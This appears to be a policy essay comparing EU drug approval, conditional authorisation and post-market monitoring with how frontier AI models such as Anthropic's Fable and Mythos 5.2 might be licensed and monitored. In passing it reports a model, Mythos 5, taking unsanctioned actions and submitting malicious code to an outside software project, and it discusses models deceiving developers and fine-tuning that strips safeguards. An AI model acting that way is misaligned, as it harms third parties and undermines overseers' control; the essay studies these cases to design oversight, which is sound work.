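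### What a marketing authorisation covers

An EU marketing authorisation applies to a substance that a company makes in a particular way and sells for a particular purpose. The company must specify the active ingredient, the manufacturing process, the permitted level of each impurity, and the strength and form, such as a 5 mg tablet. The authorisation also states the dose and the indication, meaning the disease the medicine treats and the patients it is for. One substance can therefore become several products. Novo Nordisk has separate authorisations for semaglutide as Ozempic, for type 2 diabetes, and as Wegovy, for weight management, with different maximum doses.

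Doctors may prescribe a medicine outside its indication, as many did with Ozempic for weight loss. The company may not promote this "off-label" use, and the CHMP has not weighed its benefits and risks.

A company that changes an authorised medicine needs a "variation" to its authorisation. Under the rules in force in 2026, the procedure depends on how much the change could matter. The company only has to tell the regulator about a trivial change, such as a new company address. For some other minor changes, it gives notice and waits 30 days for objections. A new indication needs approval first, usually after an assessment of 60 or 90 days. A new strength or a switch from injection to tablet generally needs an application that the CHMP assesses much like one for a new medicine. Companies can also agree with the regulator in advance how they will test a planned manufacturing change. If the results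 meet the agreed criteria, the change goes through a lighter procedure.

### How the CHMP weighed lecanemab

The template that EMA gives rapporteurs for their day 80 reports also sets the order in which they weigh benefits and risks. They describe the disease and the existing treatments, then the favourable effects and the doubts about them, then the unfavourable effects and the doubts about those. They put the main figures in an "Effects Table", discuss how much each effect matters, and then judge the balance of benefits and risks.

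The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab shows how much the balance depends on who will take the medicine. In July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusal because it thought the drug's small effect on mental decline did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Most of the affected patients had no symptoms, but some had large bleeds and went to hospital. In the re-examination, the committee looked separately at patients with no more than one copy of the ApoE4 gene variant, because people with two copies face the highest risk. The table gives the main results for this group after 18 months.

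| Effect | Lecanemab | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening on an 18-point dementia scale | 1.22 points | 1.75 points | 0.53 points less |
| Brain swelling on scans | 8.9% | 1.3% | 7.6 percentage points more |
| Small brain bleeds on scans | 12.9% | 6.8% | 6.1 percentage points more |

In the trial, 12.6% of all patients on lecanemab had brain swelling. In November 2024 the CHMP recommended approval for the lower-risk group, with regular brain scans as a precaution. The main change since July was the narrower indication, since the substance and the trial were the same.

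The members had to judge whether a benefit of half a point on a dementia scale was worth the risk of brain swelling, because no formula converts one into the other. A patient can then make the same judgement with a doctor, and refuse the drug if they decide it is not worth the risk.

### Fable and Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two products built on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the more permissive safeguards on Mythos as the only difference between the two.

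A committee that approved only the weights would issue one authorisation for both products. It would have to test the model's underlying abilities only once, but it would ignore the feature that led Anthropic to offer one version to everybody and restrict the other. This would be like authorising semaglutide without specifying the dose or the patients.

If the committee approved the weights together with their safeguards, Fable and Mythos would be two products, and the committee would need a precise description of each one's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, does not quite provide this. It describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" on one page and "no safeguards" on another. It also mentions a "helpful-only" version made during training, which actually has none. A committee should test that version but would have no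 reason to authorise its sale.

The weights and safeguards still do not fully determine what a user gets. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, Fable 5 passed some queries to an older model, Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On a software blog, paddo recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that users thought Fable had become less intelligent when it returned after the summer's export restrictions. The weights were the same, but a classifier (a program that screens requests) was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

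For the September pair, paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, so assessors who tested only the main model would have missed them all.

The committee could instead approve the whole deployed system, including its tools. Mythos 5.1 also powered Claude Security, which scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs for people to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers could use Claude Security, although only vetted users had direct access to Mythos. A review of deployed systems would treat it as a third product with its own benefits and risks. But other companies may build thousands of products on the same model, and no committee could assess them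 all.

The semaglutide case suggests a compromise. The developer could submit one file on the weights and then seek a separate authorisation for each product it sells directly. The committee would assess the weights only once. Each authorisation would specify the safeguards, any fallback model, the tools, the maximum running time and who may use the product. Fable and Mythos 5.2 would share most of their evidence, but the committee could approve one and refuse the other. Outside companies could build on either product without seeking their own authorisation, as long as they stayed within its specification.

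### Changes that should trigger a new review

A review body could sort changes to a model much as the EMA sorts variations. The table lists a suggested procedure for each likely change.

| Change | Suggested procedure |
|---|---|
| Faster output from the same model | Report afterwards |
| A safeguard that blocks fewer harmless requests | Give notice, with new safeguard tests |
| Fine-tuning for a narrow task | Give notice; seek approval if key test results move beyond an agreed margin |
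| Tools that let the model act in new ways, such as running code or making payments | Get approval first |
| A running time longer than the tested maximum | Get approval first |
| Removal of a safeguard, or wider access to a less restricted version | Get approval first |
| A new model trained from scratch | New application |

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) is the hardest change to classify, because a small amount can improve a model's legal drafting or stop it refusing harmful requests. Test results indicate how important the change is better than the amount of training does. New tools and longer running times don't change the weights, but a model that failed to finish a network attack within its time limit might succeed if given ten times as long.

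A few sentences of text can change how safe a product is. On the claude.ai website, Anthropic gives its models standing instructions, some of them about safety. According to Anthropic, these instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so a product with the same weights but without them would be less safe. Developers also relax safeguards on purpose. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is more like a new indication for a medicine than a correction to the old product.

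Developers would make many such changes every month, and a full review of each would bring their work to a halt. Like drug companies, they could agree on tests with the review body in advance. For example, a developer might get permission to update a classifier whenever it liked, provided that each new version withstood a fixed set of attacks that the review body could rerun.

The AI Act covers modified models, but for a different purpose. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider with duties of its own. As a rule of thumb, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's documentation then has to cover only the modification.

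This rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold for a modifier is 2 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters on a million word fragments takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations (six per parameter for each fragment). That is less than one three-millionth of the threshold, but it could be enough to weaken the model's safeguards.

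The guidelines apply a different test to the original developer, treating everything it builds from one large initial training run as the same model. Fable and Mythos 5.2 would presumably count as one. But developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must update their risk assessment when a model's abilities change materially, which the Code says can happen through further training, new tools or more computing power during use. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the assessment before release. This is already fairly close to a variation, except that the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

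### Carpenter and Ezell's objections in 2026

Carpenter and Ezell give four reasons why approval regulation fits frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks may spread, and many different organisations take part in building and using a model. Carpenter explains much of the reasoning in an earlier draft that he wrote alone, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

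Carpenter warned that defining the product too broadly could spread regulators' attention over so many models that they miss a dangerous one, while defining it too narrowly could let a dangerous model escape review. He expected cheap adaptation of existing models, and eventually models that build other models, to make both problems worse. Regulators also need comparable units for their statistics. Drug regulators can combine results from thousands of patients because everyone took the same drug, but combined results from many different versions of a model may not be evidence about any of them.

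Events in 2026 support much of this objection. Between 9 June and 9 November, Anthropic released three pairs of Fable and Mythos models, all within the time the EMA has for one standard assessment. It also released Opus 5.5, from a less expensive range, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document. A definition based on measured abilities would have covered Opus 5.5, which a law limited to a developer's flagship would have missed. Developers already publish many of the measurements this definition would need.

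The objection about uncertainty concerns two kinds of ignorance. Under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under deep ambiguity, they cannot even complete the list. Drug regulators rarely face either to the same degree as reviewers of frontier AI. They know that many drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and roughly what happens to patients who suffer it. Carpenter notes that medicine took a century or more to learn this much.

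He illustrates what regulators need with a simple model from insurance. The total harm by time *t* is *X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>, where *N*(*t*) is the number of harmful events by then and each *Y* is the harm from one event. If events happen at a steady average rate and the harm from each is independent of that rate, the expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by the average harm per event. For AI, testers have begun to count some events, such as Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in July. But nobody has a sound basis for estimating the average harm, because one extremely bad event could outweigh all the others.

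Developers have at least started to list what could go wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes specific ways a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could cause a catastrophe, and argues that this "threat modeling is sufficient". It also acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. After the summer's cyber testing incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". These labels fairly reflect the uncertainty, but a committee could not put them into Carpenter's formula.

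There are more measurements of biological risk, but no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to write reports on a biological problem. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear how high a score would have changed its conclusion. The CHMP has no fixed cut-off for side effects either, but it can compare a new drug's side effects with those of drugs already in use.

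Carpenter suggests that regulators supplement statistics with "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems work out in detail how harms that have never happened could unfold. The aim is to counter the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible. He adds that a terrifying scenario does not by itself justify the strictest rule, because regulators must also consider how people would respond.

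The objection that risks can spread has become stronger. The malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted in July could have reached everyone who installed the software if the maintainer had accepted it. Carpenter also expects developers to favour countries where requirements are cheaper to meet, and concludes that AI rules would need to match across borders far more than drug rules do.

Having many organisations involved is a smaller problem when regulating developers than when regulating the companies that use their models. Carpenter thinks approval regulation is more practical when an industry has few producers, and only a handful of companies develop frontier models in 2026, but a vast number use them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that Walmart would count as an AI company if the "AI market" included every firm that builds an AI system for its own use.

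Carpenter still sees value in trying some form of approval regulation, because regulators learn by doing. The US began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from sale, and required review before sale only in 1938. By 1962, when Congress demanded proof that drugs worked, the FDA had already developed much of the method for assessing that proof. He suggests that governments could start regulating AI with registration and disclosure, and study what they learn. AI policies may also be easier to reverse than medical ones, because companies, professions and regulators have not yet organised themselves around them.

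The EU's notification duty and US state disclosure laws amount to a first trial of this gradual learning, which Carpenter and Ezell also emphasise. The weakness of learning gradually, as Carpenter acknowledges, is that the most severe harms could be hard to recover from. The FDA could learn from its early mistakes because none of them threatened the whole country.

### Benefits to users and risks to everyone else

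A patient taking lecanemab receives both the possible benefit and the risk. A frontier model may save a programmer hours of work while exposing a stranger to the risk that somebody else will use it to attack the stranger's hospital. The stranger has not consented to that risk and cannot avoid it by refusing to use the model.

Adding up benefits and harms can hide how uncertain a risk is and who bears it. Suppose 10 million people each gain €100 a year from a model, or €1 billion in total, and the model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack costing €500 billion. The expected loss is €500 million a year, so the model appears to do more good than harm. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is €5 billion. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. Even if the first figure were right, the people worst hit by the attack might have gained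 nothing from the model.

The AI Now Institute distinguishes between an AI system's users and its "subjects", the people it is used on. For example, an employer may use a system to screen job applicants, who often do not know about it and cannot challenge the result. If a committee invited only users to describe the benefits, as the CHMP consults patients, it would not hear from the people who bear much of the harm.

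Some medicines also affect people who do not take them. Many vaccines make the people who receive them less likely to infect others. The oral polio vaccine can also harm others, because it contains a live, weakened virus that can spread and, in rare cases, regain the ability to cause paralysis. Many countries have switched to an injected vaccine without this risk. Regulators could count polio cases and identify the strain responsible. Harm from an AI model may be harder to trace, because investigators of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

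Antibiotic resistance is closer to AI misuse, since each treatment adds slightly to the danger to other people. Health authorities respond mainly by limiting use. In 2016 the EMA advised EU countries to cut sales of colistin for animals by about 65%, because doctors needed it as a last resort against resistant infections in people. Restricting Mythos to vetted organisations follows similar logic. Unlike bacteria, though, criminals can deliberately evade restrictions, for example by lying on an application form.

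Companies must also assess what a medicine could do to the environment, for example when patients excrete it and it reaches rivers. Under the 2004 reforms, regulators can require precautions but are not supposed to refuse a human medicine on environmental grounds. The Commission's 2023 proposal for the new medicines law would have allowed refusal if a company's assessment was inadequate. An AI committee would need at least that power, because harm to people who don't use the model is the main reason for reviewing it.

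The best precedent may be the EMA's work on veterinary medicines. For these products, the benefit-risk balance in EU law includes risks to people and the environment, and the risk of resistance. An antibiotic that helps a cow may leave traces in the milk people drink. The EMA therefore assesses how much residue is safe, and the farmer must wait after treatment before selling the milk. A large benefit to the cow does not justify unsafe milk. An AI committee could similarly set a limit on the risk to outsiders, then weigh the remaining risks against the benefits to users.

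The committee would also need evidence of those benefits. The AI Now Institute argues that AI policy has focused on harm and rarely asked developers to prove that their products work. Anthropic's examples of what Fable and Mythos 5.2 can do include solving two problems in the physics of black holes and producing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results are impressive, but the committee would also want to know how much the model helps an ordinary customer, and how much of that help a weaker model could give.

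### Approval by model, by risk or by use

A committee could give one opinion on the whole model. This would make responsibility clear, and the members could consider how risks combine, for example when a model is good at both hacking and deceiving people. But they would have to weigh every benefit against every harm, including harms nobody has thought of. The AI Now Institute thinks this problem may be intractable for base models and suggests that financial regulation, with its methods for systemic risk, may be a better guide. Carpenter compares tests of AI models to regulators' stress tests of banks, but knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a company releases a product.

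Approval by category of risk is more manageable. Cyber specialists would decide only whether a product's cyber risk was acceptable, biologists would do the same for biological weapons, and a third group would consider misaligned behaviour. The US order already takes a similar approach by asking the NSA to classify models by cyber capability, and Fable's separate safeguards for cybersecurity and biology also fit this division well. The division would miss harms that belong to no category, so somebody would have to watch for new kinds of harm and for combinations of risks.

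Approving a model for one use at a time, such as reading X-rays or advising on loans, is the closest match to approving a drug for an indication. AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review works best at this level, because assessors can check whether a product does its job and whom it harms. Existing regulators can often carry out these reviews, and medical device law already covers much diagnostic software. But there are many uses to review. If 2,000 companies applied, a body completing 133 applications a year, as the EMA did in 2025, would need 15 years to assess them all. Approval by use would also miss deliberate misuse such as extortion, because criminals would not apply for approval.

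The most workable arrangement is probably to review each of the developer's own products by category of risk, with a fixed limit on danger to outsiders in each category. For example, Fable 5.2 might pass in every category for general use, while Mythos 5.2 might pass in cybersecurity only for vetted defenders. Regulators of medicine, banking and other fields would then judge particular uses, whose benefits they can measure. They would need the developer's documentation of the underlying model, which the AI Now Institute regards as the minimum for evaluating anything built on it.

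## Conditional approval and monitoring after release

Tests before release leave so much unknown about a frontier model that a committee that could only approve or refuse it would often have no good choice. For medicines, the EMA has a third option, which is to recommend a conditional marketing authorisation. This lets a company sell a medicine for one year at a time while it completes studies that the agency would normally want to see first.

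### The four tests for a conditional authorisation

Companies can use this route for medicines against seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, for orphan medicines, and for medicines to be used in a public health emergency. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report on the scheme's first ten years, lists four tests that the medicine must pass:

- The benefit-risk balance is positive on the data available so far.
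- The company is likely to be able to provide comprehensive data later.
- The medicine will fulfil an unmet medical need.
- The benefit to public health of having the medicine immediately outweighs the risk of deciding without the missing data.

"Unmet medical need" means that the EU has no satisfactory authorised treatment for the disease, or that the new medicine would be a major advance on the existing ones.

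Applications fail mainly on the benefit-risk balance. EMA counted 22 unsuccessful applications in the first ten years, and a negative balance was a reason in every one. The CHMP also found in four cases that early access was not worth the risk, in two that the medicine would not fulfil an unmet need, and in one that the company was unlikely to produce the data. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, which covers 2021 to 2025, also found that a negative balance was the most common problem.

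*Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (European Commission, 2006) places "specific obligations" on a company that passes. The company must complete ongoing studies or start new ones to confirm that the medicine's risk-benefit balance is positive. The authorisation includes a public list of these studies and their deadlines. The company must apply for renewal at least six months before the one-year authorisation expires and attach an interim report (PPRI, *Conditional marketing authorisation*). The first report therefore comes when the medicine has been on sale for six months at most.

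Once the company has met its obligations, the Commission can convert the authorisation into a standard one. If the results are bad, it can narrow the indication, refuse renewal or revoke the authorisation. But if the company applies for renewal on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, so the medicine stays on sale during a long dispute.

EMA grants approval under exceptional circumstances when comprehensive data cannot be obtained at all, because there are too few patients, collecting the data would be unethical, or scientific knowledge is still too limited. As with conditional approval, the company has obligations and the agency monitors the medicine, but nobody expects the data ever to be complete.

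### The record since 2006

The EU granted 30 conditional authorisations between July 2006 and June 2016. By the end of that period, 11 had become standard authorisations and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn the other two, both pandemic flu vaccines, for commercial reasons. Regulators had not revoked or suspended any. Companies took about four years on average to provide comprehensive data, and they mostly kept to their timetables. Of 87 obligations, 11 had their deadlines extended by more than a year, and only 3 changed substantially in scope.

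The absence of revocations looks less impressive now. The authorisations that were still conditional in 2016 were all at most five years old, and one of the 30 medicines, Translarna, has since lost its authorisation.

Use of conditional authorisation has grown. Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*, counted 89 conditional authorisations by the end of 2023, 42 of them from the previous four years, including 7 for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. In 2025 the CHMP recommended 8 more, about 15% of its positive opinions on products other than biosimilars and generics. It also recommended 2 approvals under exceptional circumstances.

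The most detailed recent figures are for cancer. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed all 26 cancer medicines that received conditional authorisation in those six years. By 31 March 2025, 14 (54%) were still conditional, 10 (38%) had converted and 2 (8%) had left the market. They estimated the median time to conversion or withdrawal at 4.46 years. Some of the 14 were approved as late as 2022, so they had had little time to convert. But according to the paper's dates, 4 had passed the last deadline for their obligations, one by three years. The companies were not necessarily late, since the agency may still have been assessing their data.

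The original evidence for these medicines was thin. Of the 28 main trials, 26 had no comparison group, and the median trial measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients. Of the 18 medicines scored on a standard European scale of clinical benefit, only 3 showed a substantial benefit.

Maksimova and colleagues warn of "benefit slippage", in which a strict standard loosens case by case because each new product resembles one that regulators have already accepted. In the scheme's first decade, fewer than half of the successful companies asked for conditional approval in their initial application, and most of the others asked during the assessment. For 18 of the 26 cancer medicines, the company asked at the start. Companies seem to have learned how little evidence they need, and an AI regulator that offers provisional licences could face the same problem.

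### Four medicines whose benefits later trials did not confirm

| Medicine and disease | Authorised | Result of the later trial | Authorisation ended | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lartruvo, soft tissue cancer | November 2016 | Median survival of 20.4 months, against 19.8 on placebo | July 2019 | 2 years 8 months |
| Adakveo, sickle cell disease | October 2020 | 2.5 painful crises in the first year, against 2.3 on placebo | August 2023 | 2 years 10 months |
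| Ocaliva, a liver disease | December 2016 | No difference in deaths, transplants or liver failure | November 2024 | 7 years 11 months |
| Translarna, Duchenne muscular dystrophy | July 2014 | Walking distance fell by 82 metres, against 90 on placebo | March 2025 | 10 years 8 months |

The FDA approved Lartruvo in October 2016 based on a trial with 133 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *No new patients should take Lilly's cancer drug Lartruvo, say regulators*, and the EU followed a month later. In that trial, patients who took Lartruvo with the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin lived almost 12 months longer than those who took doxorubicin alone. The larger trial the EMA had demanded, ANNOUNCE, found practically no difference. In January 2019, the company announced this result and the EMA told doctors not to start new patients on the drug. EMA's *Lartruvo* describes the drug's conditional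 authorisation as the first to be revoked.

Adakveo lost its authorisation almost as quickly. EMA's *Revocation of authorisation for sickle cell disease medicine Adakveo* (2023) explains that the company also submitted data from other studies and from ordinary use, but most of these data lacked a comparison group and could not outweigh a negative randomised trial. Patients on Adakveo had more serious treatment-related side effects than those on placebo.

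Regulators approved Ocaliva because it improved blood markers of liver damage. A later trial measured outcomes that matter to patients and found no benefit. The Commission revoked the authorisation on 30 August 2024, but five days later the President of the General Court suspended the revocation while the court considered the case. He lifted the suspension on 26 November, according to EMA's *Ocaliva*. The company may still supply existing patients through compassionate use programmes.

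Translarna shows how long a company can keep a conditional approval after its confirmatory trials fail. The first trial failed, but its results suggested that boys whose walking was already declining might benefit. The CHMP asked for a second trial focused on them, and that failed too. EMA's *Translarna* describes what followed. The CHMP recommended against renewal in September 2023 and again in January 2024, after a re-examination. The Commission then asked the CHMP to consider more data, and the EMA convened a new expert group because of the Hopveus judgment on conflicts of interest. The CHMP recommended against renewal in June 2024, and once more after a second re-examination.

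The Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025, 18 months after the first negative opinion. PTC Therapeutics (2025), the manufacturer, pointed out that individual countries could still allow use of the drug. France stopped paying for it that June, according to Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025). An Italian patients' association sued to annul the refusal, but Cuatrecasas' *The GCEU denies standing to a patients' association* (2026) reports that the General Court ruled the case inadmissible in January 2026.

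The EU has ended the conditional authorisations of several medicines in recent years, including Adakveo, Ocaliva, Translarna and the blood cancer drug Blenrep. Such withdrawals used to be rarer. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* fairly argued in 2023 that regulators hardly ever reversed conditional approvals in practice, and gave as its example Translarna, which then cost more than €200,000 a year per patient. Withdrawal takes months when one clear trial fails, but years when patients have no alternative and the company can point to a promising subgroup. It need not be final, since the CHMP recommended Blenrep again in 2025.

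### How the PRAC watches medicines in use

The four medicines failed because they did not work well enough, which was for the CHMP to judge. The PRAC mainly looks for harm, and does so for all medicines, not only those with conditional approval.

The PRAC starts from the risk management plan it reviewed during the assessment. Companies also send periodic safety update reports, normally every six months for the first two years on the market, then yearly for two years, then every three years. Each report must estimate how many people have taken the medicine. Without that figure, the PRAC could not tell whether 50 cases of liver damage pointed to a serious problem or were about the number expected among ten million patients.

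Between these reports, assessors search for signals, which are signs of a new risk or a change in a known one. Doctors, patients and companies send suspected side effects to a European database, EudraVigilance. Companies have 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days for others. Since the database covers only people who had a problem, assessors compare proportions of reports. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports on a drug mention liver failure, compared with 5,000 of the 1,000,000 reports on all other drugs. The reporting odds ratio is (20/980) ÷ (5,000/995,000), or about 4.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.3. This gives assessors a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the drug causes liver failure, because doctors may have read about the risk and started reporting it more often.

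If a signal looks serious, a national agency or the Commission can start a referral, a formal EU-wide review of the medicine. In an urgent referral, the PRAC has 60 days to make a recommendation, and a country can suspend the medicine on its own territory in the meantime.

Most results are less drastic than a withdrawal. EMA's examples for 2025 include a warning card about suicidal thoughts for men taking finasteride for hair loss, and advice to give a chikungunya vaccine only where the risk of infection is significant. The agency also kept the sickle cell drug Oxbryta off the market because trials had shown more deaths among those taking it. It relaxed the requirements for the schizophrenia drug clozapine, allowing less frequent blood tests because the main danger turned out to shrink over time.

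Doctors and patients do not report many side effects, and outsiders cannot always check the follow-up studies. BMJ Group (2026) describes research which found that companies and other sponsors do not post the protocols and results of registered post-authorisation studies as fully as they should.

### Incident reports without a count of uses

AI laws have begun to copy the requirement to report serious cases. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), California's law, in force since January 2026, sets a deadline of 15 days, and New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets one of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines that depend on the harm.

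| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU medicines law | 15 days for a serious suspected side effect |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

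The AI reporting deadlines are at least as short as those for medicines, but the AI rules require much less to be reported. California's law covers catastrophic harm, death or injury caused by stolen or altered weights or by loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. When Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July, nobody was hurt and the target was an outside maintainer. If a customer's copy had done the same, Anthropic would probably not have had to tell California. Medicines regulators also want reports of mild cases, because a cluster of them can reveal a danger before anyone dies. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

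A reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic found its summer incidents by searching old transcripts, and missed one at first. A developer that never searches has nothing to report, so the law should require regular searches as well as prompt reports.

None of these deadlines requires developers to report how often people used the model. Suppose Model A has 12 incidents in a year over 1.2 billion tasks, and Model B has 3 over 30 million. Model B has fewer incidents but is ten times as risky per task, with a rate of 1 in 10 million compared with 1 in 100 million for Model A. Developers already have these totals, because they charge for most use and log it. They could report them quarterly by type of task, since a billion requests for recipes are little evidence of how safe a model is when it runs code. AI regulators could easily measure exposure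 better than the PRAC, which has to estimate it from sales and prescriptions.

### A conditional approval for a model

Imagine that a developer applies to sell a model with relaxed cyber safeguards, so that defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. The two assessment teams think it useful but cannot say how often it would attack systems outside its assignment. The committee could approve it on terms like these:

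| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Users | 200 vetted organisations with ten named users each |
| Access | Through the developer's servers only, with complete logs |
| Study 1, due in month 2 | An independent team repeats the most important attack tests |
| Study 2, due in month 4 | A randomised trial compares defenders who have the model with defenders who have the best product already approved |
| Study 3, monthly | Outside reviewers search the logs for unauthorised actions |
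| Expiry | After six months, unless the committee has renewed the approval by then |
| Suspension | Within 24 hours of a confirmed attack on an outside system, or if lesser unauthorised actions exceed the agreed rate |

The expiry rule is deliberately different from the EMA's. A drug company earns money during a dispute over renewal, so it has an incentive to prolong the dispute. If the approval lapsed on a fixed date, the developer would want to finish the studies early.

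A single attack on somebody else's system is enough to be a trigger, but for lesser actions the committee needs to set a numerical rate. If each user gives the model 50 tasks a day, 2,000 users will produce 9 million tasks in 90 days. Suppose the committee tolerates one minor unauthorised action per million tasks, such as reading a file the user had not opened to the model. At that rate, it should expect 9 in 90 days. If the actions are independent, there is only about a 4% chance of 15 or more, so 15 would be a reasonable trigger.

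Suspension should stop new work at once but might let defenders finish repairs they have already begun. The EMA makes similar allowances, as it did for patients already taking Ocaliva.

### How Anthropic staged access to Mythos

Anthropic has already put part of conditional approval into practice without a regulator. From April to September 2026, it released each new Mythos model only to selected users. In June, it released Fable, which has stronger safeguards, to the public. Since November, organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

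This resembles a conditional approval because it limits who has access, and it probably gave defenders some of the head start that the US order is meant to give "trusted partners". But Anthropic chose the users itself and decided when to admit more. No outside body required it to complete studies or set a date for access to end. After the July incident, nobody was obliged to decide whether Mythos 5 should stay in use. The most abrupt interruption came in June, when US export restrictions cut off foreign users of both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. With a published trigger, customers would have known in advance what could end their access.

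The sequence also shows a weakness in the six-month design. Mythos 5.1 followed Mythos 5 after 12 weeks, so the results of a trial due in month 4 would have described a model that had already been replaced. The obligations should therefore pass to the successor, since a developer could otherwise escape all of them by releasing models quickly. A developer that launched a new version before finishing a study would have to complete the study, on whichever version the committee chose, before widening access to either version.

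### Whether AI has unmet needs

For a medicine, an unmet need is one that people with a particular disease have, and the CHMP can check which treatments are already available to them. Even so, regulators and other interested parties define the term differently. A review cited by Maksimova and colleagues found 16 definitions.

The test of unmet need could easily become meaningless for a general-purpose model. Nearly every new frontier model does something better than the last, so if a need as broad as "better AI" counted, every developer could claim to meet it, and conditional approval would no longer be an exception.

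The unmet-need test makes more sense for a specific group with a specific task. Hospitals, for example, need to repair their software before criminals have an equally good tool. The developer would have to show that approved products cannot do this job. Another model could also soon meet the need, since Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1's cyber results three weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released. If Opus 5.5 had been approved for the same defenders with suitable safeguards, the case for a special approval of Mythos 5.1 would have ended within a month. A committee should therefore check at each renewal whether the need is still unmet.

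### Whether full data would ever arrive

Cancer medicines with conditional approval took a median of 4.46 years to convert to standard approval or leave the market, about 19 times as long as the 12 weeks between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. If "comprehensive data" meant the same for an AI model as for a medicine, no developer could honestly promise to provide it.

Some gaps in the evidence would close over time. Reviewers would learn a good deal about accidents from the nine million tasks in the example. If they found no attacks on outside systems, and the tasks were independent, the true rate of such attacks would probably be below 1 in 3 million. A randomised trial could measure the benefit to defenders in a few months.

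Releasing a model only to vetted hospitals and banks, however, provides almost no evidence about how people would deliberately misuse it if everyone had access, because these users are unlikely to try to extort money or build a weapon. Researchers also cannot give the model to criminals to measure the harm they would cause. The data are missing for two of the reasons the EMA recognises for exceptional circumstances: collecting them would be unethical, and the science is immature.

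An honest system would therefore split the approval, treating misuse separately from accidents and benefits. The developer would have to meet conditional obligations on accidents and benefits by set deadlines, and could then earn a standard approval on those points. For misuse, the committee would acknowledge that the evidence may never be complete, and would keep the restrictions and monitoring for as long as the product was on sale, or until better defences reduced the danger. Treating six months of clean logs as proof that the misuse question was settled would be a serious case of benefit slippage.

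The remaining tests are easier to apply to AI models. The committee could judge the benefit-risk balance more easily for a small group of vetted users than for everybody, though it would still need a fixed limit on danger to people outside that group. Whether immediate availability is worth the risk depends largely on how quickly the committee could reverse its decision.

### Hosted models and published weights

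Customers use a hosted model by sending requests to computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. The developer can close an account, switch off a tool or shut down the model for everyone within hours, without customers' cooperation. A medicine recall is slower because patients already have tablets at home. But even after a hosted model is shut down, users keep the code and attack methods it wrote for them, and a competitor may have trained another model on its answers.

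Once people have copied a model's published weights, they can run the model on their own machines without an internet connection, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A regulator could order the developer and the main download sites to remove the weights, and law-abiding companies might stop using the model, but the people the regulator worries about most would keep their copies.

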